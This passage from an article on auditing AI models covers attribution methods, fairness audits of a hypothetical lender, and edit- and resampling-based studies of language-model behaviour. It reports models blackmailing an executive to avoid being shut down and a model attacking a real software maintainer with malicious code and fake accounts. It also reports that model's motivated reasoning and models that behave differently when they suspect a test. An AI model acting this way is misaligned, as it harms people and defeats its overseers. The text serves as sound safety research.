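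One objection is that the scores now explain a corrected model, and the researchers say that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier. If the hospital uses the original classifier, nobody receives the corrected outputs. A defender can answer that the two models should nearly always agree on intact scans, and that the correction only turns the original model's response to black squares into a more reasonable response to missing information.

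This defense is stronger for MCal than for retraining because MCal's correction uses only the original logits. If the model ignores a feature, hiding it leaves the logits unchanged, so a single correction still gives that feature a score of zero. With separate corrections for different levels of masking, hiding one more feature can change which correction applies, so an ignored feature may get a small nonzero score.

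MCal corrects only the logits, so it cannot distinguish scans with and without a visible tumor if black patches lead the classifier to produce identical logits for both. The training target is also questionable when the mask covers the tumor, because the label is still "tumor". With enough such pairs, MCal learns how often the classifier predicts "tumor" for the intact scan when the masked logits are similar. That is a sensible guess when information is missing, but it depends on the scans used for fitting as well as on the classifier.

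### Refitting without the feature

An analyst can also drop a feature from the table, train a new model on the remaining columns and measure how much accuracy falls. Every model then receives complete inputs of the kind it was trained on. Dropping each feature in turn takes one extra training run per feature, while Shapley values based on refitting need a model for every subset of features. For example, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* used 1,024 forests to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs.

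Refitting is useful for deciding which data to collect. If a hospital wants to know whether it can stop collecting a measurement, it should train a model without that measurement and check how well it performs. Refitting is much less informative about the model already in use, because it has the same problem with redundant features as ROAR. If two features are always equal, both score zero, even if the model in use relies on them.

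The regression estimators in Olsen and colleagues' comparison also fit new models to subsets of features, but they predict the original model's outputs instead of the true outcomes. This matters when the original model is wrong. For example, if it returns the same prediction for everyone, those regressions correctly give every feature a score of zero. Models refitted to the true outcomes would give nonzero scores to features that predict those outcomes, even though no feature affected the original model's predictions.

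Measuring a minor feature's score by refitting also requires repeated training runs, because two models trained on the same columns with different random seeds can differ in accuracy by more than the feature contributes.

The table compares the five kinds of remedy.

| Remedy | What the scores estimate | Access needed | Cost | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic draws | The original model's expected output given the visible features | Model outputs and data | Up to one fitted distribution or regression per subset | A wrong distribution, or credit for unused features |
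| Restricted region | The original model's interventional effects among plausible inputs | Model outputs and data | One classifier or density estimate, plus discarded draws | A badly chosen or very thin region |
| Training on masks | The behavior of a new model that has learned to handle masks | Training data and the ability to train | A longer training run and some accuracy | The explained model is not the one in use |
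| Corrected outputs | The original model's masked outputs, adjusted toward its intact predictions | Logits for intact and masked inputs | Seconds of fitting, plus the model runs | Masking has already destroyed the information in the logits |
| Refitting | How much a feature helps to predict the outcome | Training data and the ability to train | One training run per feature or per subset | The scores do not show what the original model uses |

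## Consequences for safety and fairness audits

How an auditor should measure a model's reliance on a feature depends on what the audit has to find out. Three questions come up often:

- Does the model compute with this input? This calls for the interventional value function, which changes the input and leaves the others alone.
- Do the model's decisions track this attribute, either directly or through a proxy (a feature that stands in for it, as a neighborhood can for ethnicity)? This calls for the conditional value function, which compares cases that really occur.
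- What will the model do when conditions change? Both value functions average over existing data, so the auditor has to run the model under the new conditions.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues recommend interventional scores for most explanations, because the goal is usually to explain the model itself. Fairness audits are often an exception, because many auditors want to know who gets a loan rather than how the lender's formula works.

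### A lender with a proxy for ethnicity

A hypothetical city has two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B. In group B, 90% of people live in the West district and 10% in the East. In group A, the proportions are reversed. A lender collects each applicant's ethnicity and district, and a model uses them to calculate a risk score. The table compares three possible models and gives the Shapley values for an applicant from group B who lives in the West.

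| How the model scores risk | Group B's average minus group A's | Interventional value of ethnicity | Conditional value of ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points for living in the West | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 points for belonging to group B | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 points for the West, minus 16 for group B | 0 | −8 | −0.8 |

The model that uses only the district gives an average score of 10 overall, 18 for group B, and 20 for anyone in the West. The conditional Shapley value of ethnicity is therefore ½(18 − 10) + ½(20 − 20) = 4. The interventional value is 0 because changing the ethnicity on a form never changes the score.

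An auditor who wants to know whether this lender disadvantages group B could see the interventional value of 0 and wrongly clear the model. If the lender approves only applicants who score below 10, it approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a ratio of 0.11. Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, cites a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that compares hiring rates in this way. Under the guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. (The paper describes 0.8 as an upper limit, which reverses the rule.)

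The conditional value can cause a false alarm about the same model. An auditor who wants to know whether the formula includes ethnicity could see a value of 4 and wrongly accuse the lender of using it. The lender could refute the accusation by resubmitting any application with a different ethnicity and getting the same score.

The model that subtracts 16 points for group B is harder to judge from either attribution score. Its group averages are equal, but two neighbors who differ only in ethnicity get scores 16 points apart. An auditor cannot infer either fact from the conditional value of −0.8. That value is the average change in the expected score from learning the applicant's ethnicity first (0) and from learning it after the district (−1.6).

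The auditor can answer both questions about the present with better methods than Shapley values. To find out whether decisions correlate with ethnicity, the auditor only needs to compare the groups' average scores on real applications, without masking. To find out whether the model uses the ethnicity field, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in that field. Both applications in each pair are realistic here, because some people from each group live in each district. In a completely segregated city, one application in every pair would combine an ethnicity and a district that never occur together, and the model's output for it might be arbitrary.

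None of these measurements predicts the gap between the groups when the lender expands to a new city. If the lender uses the district-only model in a city where both groups are spread evenly over the two districts, the gap falls from 16 points to 0. In a completely segregated city, it rises to 20. The interventional value of ethnicity is 0 in all three cities, so the lender has to run the model on applications from the new city to measure the gap there.

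Sridhar and colleagues also warn that a developer can make a model look innocuous on perturbed inputs while it relies on race or gender.

### Setting a limit on influence

Ruess would define fairness as a limit on the share of variance in a model's decisions that a sensitive attribute explains. Owen and Prieur compute Shapley effects from this explained variance. In the district-only model, ethnicity explains 64% of the variance in risk scores. Ruess then recommends the Shapley effects themselves, which reduce ethnicity's share to 32% because they split that 64% between ethnicity and district. If the form also contained a postcode that exactly matched the district, ethnicity's share would drop to 21%.

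A regulator who set the limit at 40% would therefore fail the lender on explained variance and pass it on Shapley effects. Ruess argues that Shapley effects and their extension to groups of inputs are the only way to measure fairness if we accept a few principles for dividing credit among inputs. But a regulator who asks whether decisions vary with ethnicity has no reason to divide the credit between ethnicity and other inputs, especially a proxy through which the lender discriminates.

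Ruess makes a stronger point about combinations of attributes. He cites the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's account of a discrimination suit by Black women, which failed because the employer had hired women, although those women were white. A statistical audit can miss discrimination in the same way. Suppose that four groups of equal size apply for loans, and the lender approves 70% of white women and Black men but only 30% of white men and Black women. The approval rate is then 50% for women, for men, for Black applicants and for white applicants, so an audit that checks one attribute at a time would find no disparity.

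To detect such cases, Ruess uses a Shapley-type interaction score for gender and ethnicity together. But König and colleagues showed that when features are dependent, redundancy can cancel an interaction. Comparing the four approval rates directly is safer if each group has enough applicants to estimate its rate.

### Edits to prompts and transcripts

To find out what caused a refusal, a deception or a harmful action, auditors of language models also delete or edit part of a prompt, a transcript or a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). They then run the model many times and compare how often the behavior occurs.

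An edit can leave a scenario incoherent. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which an AI system called Alex reads a company's email. Alex learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him.

Suppose an auditor deletes the chief executive's announcement of the wipe, to see whether the threat of shutdown drives the blackmail. Three other emails still mention the wipe, and one of them is a reply to the deleted message. The model may continue the blackmail because the wipe is still in its input, or stop because the story no longer makes sense. Deleting all four emails would remove the threat, but also other details, such as who has access to the server room.

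An edit can also make a scenario look like a test. Suppose an agent carries out a harmful action in 60% of runs, but never when it suspects a test. An auditor adds a sentence saying that the target is a real person. The sentence is so conspicuous that the agent suspects a test in half of the runs, and the rate of harmful action falls to 30%. An equally conspicuous sentence about something irrelevant might have had the same effect, so the auditor should try one as a control before concluding that the agent cares about real people.

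### Resampling the model's own reasoning

Macar and colleagues avoid handwritten edits by having the model rewrite its own reasoning. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For each sentence in a chain, they kept everything before it, let the model continue from that point 100 times, and sorted the results into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown. The importance of sentence i is

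$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr].$$

Here A is the outcome when the original sentence S_i stays in place, and A′ is the outcome when the model writes a new sentence T_i with a different meaning. The KL divergence is zero if the replacement does not change how often each outcome occurs.

Removing a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model often generates the same idea later in the chain. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea did not reappear. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they measured importance again using only chains that no longer contained the idea.

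Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, that would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are mostly rationalizations, but do not consider the result conclusive.

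The result concerns sentences in the reasoning, while the threat stays in the prompt throughout. A model can respond to the planned wipe without writing that it wants to survive. To measure the effect of the threat, an auditor would have to write a coherent version of the scenario without it.

### How handwritten edits compare

Macar and colleagues also compared resampled sentences with artificial ones. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical considerations. The artificial sentences were handwritten or taken from the reasoning of another model or a different run of the same model. To get the resampled sentences, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

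The artificial sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. The resampled ones had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. A similar scenario about whistleblowing showed the same pattern. The researchers also examined the text just before and after each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence or changed its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
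|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

Macar and colleagues report that models often ignored artificial sentences or quickly overrode them. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored artificial sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones. Immediate changes of plan were only slightly less common after artificial sentences than after resampled ones, though, so most of the difference in the final outcome must arise later. An auditor who inserts a handwritten warning and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the warning's content doesn't affect the model.

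The resampled sentences may have worked better partly because they were more specific. A resampled sentence fits the situation, so it may name the people involved or suggest another plan, while a handwritten one is more general. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that unfamiliarity is the whole reason for the difference.

Resampling also shares a limitation with conditional attributions, because the replacement has to be plausible given the text before it. A sentence therefore gets little credit if the earlier text already determines the outcome. Auditors may also be unable to test a particular sentence because the model never writes it. Resampling takes a lot of compute too. A chain of 50 sentences with 100 continuations each requires 5,000 runs, and Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring.

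### Influences that outlast their source

Deleting text from a prompt does not remove its influence on reasoning the model has already written. Macar and colleagues demonstrated this with multiple-choice questions and a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made a model more likely to give the hinted answer, by at least ten percentage points. For each, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

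The researchers then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of the reasoning it had written with the hint present, and let it finish 100 times. The more of that reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for the hint's influence. An auditor who deletes a hint but keeps the reasoning that followed would therefore underestimate the hint's effect. The auditor should instead have the model regenerate its reasoning from the start.

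Edits that leave a prompt ordinary are the most useful for audits. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant. They changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Résumés with either kind of name are common, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain a difference in the interview rate.

Models almost never mention such a bias in their reasoning, but it could be detected there. The researchers grouped sentences by meaning and used resampling to measure how each group affected the decision. Calling an applicant overqualified, for example, tended to lead to a rejection. The applicant's name affected which sentences appeared, and these differences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between Black women and white men. That figure comes from a regression, not resampling, and the effect was statistically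 significant for only five of the eight résumés. The researchers also chose résumés on which the model's answers varied, so the experiment does not show how common the bias is.

### Replaying a security incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

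During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known its targets were real. They started from a summary of the transcript, like those agents use to continue a long task when the full record no longer fits in memory. The summary ended just before the model submitted the malicious code.

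The researchers added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the maintainer was real or outside the scope of the exercise, and others removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the internet. They ran this continuation 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

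With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Because the samples are small, the true attack rate could be as low as 86% with the clarifications alone, and anywhere from about 3% to 31% with the added section.

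Without the direct questions, we could not tell whether the model had disregarded the evidence or overlooked the edits, as models often do with artificial sentences. Its answers changed, so it could use the new information. The explicit ban stopped most attacks, which shows that an edit to the summary could also change its behavior.

It is less clear that the model believed it was harming someone while it attacked. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked about the maintainer again after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in those runs and judged that it was evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. The model may have convinced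 itself again that the maintainer was simulated because that belief was convenient, which is a different failure from attacking someone it knows to be real.

The edits also made the summary contradictory. It could describe the maintainer as a real person outside the scope of the exercise and still end with ranked steps for attacking them. A model that wrote its own summary after learning these facts might have dropped the plan, so the experiment may overstate how firmly Mythos 5 would persist. An auditor could check this by revealing the facts earlier in the transcript and letting the model summarize them itself.

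The replays also don't show what caused the original attack. Even the version without clarifications replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, so it differed from the summary in the incident. And the clarifications changed more than one fact, since some said that the attack would not help complete the task.

### Comparing models on one transcript

Järviniemi and colleagues gave the same summary to other models. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently continued the attack even though they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. But only Mythos 5 had produced the history described in the summary, so a model that would never have created the fake accounts still had to continue from a point where they already existed.

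In a separate evaluation, the researchers ran eight models on 100 simulated security challenges in which no attack on an outsider had begun. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Yet Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 were both among the six models that often continued the attack in the replays. The results of the two tests are not fully comparable, because the replays also counted preparation for an attack. Still, whether a model continues an attack partway through a transcript it didn't produce is poor evidence of whether it would start one by itself.

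Auditors may have good reasons to start a test partway through a task, since an agent can inherit another agent's work. UK AISI has measured how often models continue sabotage that is already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. These rates don't show whether a model would choose a harmful course itself.

The evaluation with 100 scenarios gives a better indication of what a model will do under new conditions, but only if the model treats the scenarios as real. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, and Järviniemi and colleagues excluded it from their main analysis of the replays for a similar reason. A model may behave worse than it would in use if it thinks nothing is real, or better if it suspects a test of its ethics. The newer Claude models attacked less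 than Mythos 5 but also suspected such a test more often, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

They recommend that evaluators take harmful behavior seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. This is sensible because Mythos 5 also said that real people were simulated. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model has recognized that it is being tested.

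### What an audit report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. They organize their survey around five choices that define an attribution method: the value function, the reference point, the path between reference and input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. An audit report also has to connect the method to a question and show how the model responded to the altered inputs. The table applies six of the checklist items to the district-only lender and to the replays.

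| What to state | Lending model | Replayed incident |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model compute with ethnicity? | Would the model stop if it knew that the target was real? |
| Estimand | Interventional Shapley value of ethnicity | Change in the attack rate caused by the clarifications |
| Replacement rule | Values from random applicants | Handwritten changes to a summary |
| Share masked or edited | Neither field, one or both | 0 to 16 clarifications |
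| How unusual the inputs are | With one field masked, ethnicity and district mismatch in 50% of altered applications, compared with 10% of real ones | The model considered whether its tools were simulated in 9% of runs |
| Results under a second rule | Changing only the ethnicity field on real applications | Facts placed earlier, with the model writing its own summary |

Audits should report results separately for each share of masked features, because missingness bias tends to grow with that share and an average can hide that increase.

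The best check for unusual inputs depends on the type of model. For tables, an auditor can use the kind of classifier that ManifoldShap relies on. If it easily tells altered rows from real ones, the masked inputs are far from the data. For image classifiers, the auditor can report the missingness bias. For language models, the auditor can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the edited and original passages. Auditors can also ask the model afterward what the task was for, though its answer may not reflect how it interpreted the task at the time. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked whether models could tell test transcripts from real deployment data.

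A second masking rule can show how much a conclusion depends on the first, provided that both rules are used to answer the same question. An interventional score and a conditional score may disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. But if two ways of masking a word for the same purpose give different results, the report should present both rather than choose one afterward.

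The same applies to how questions are worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.
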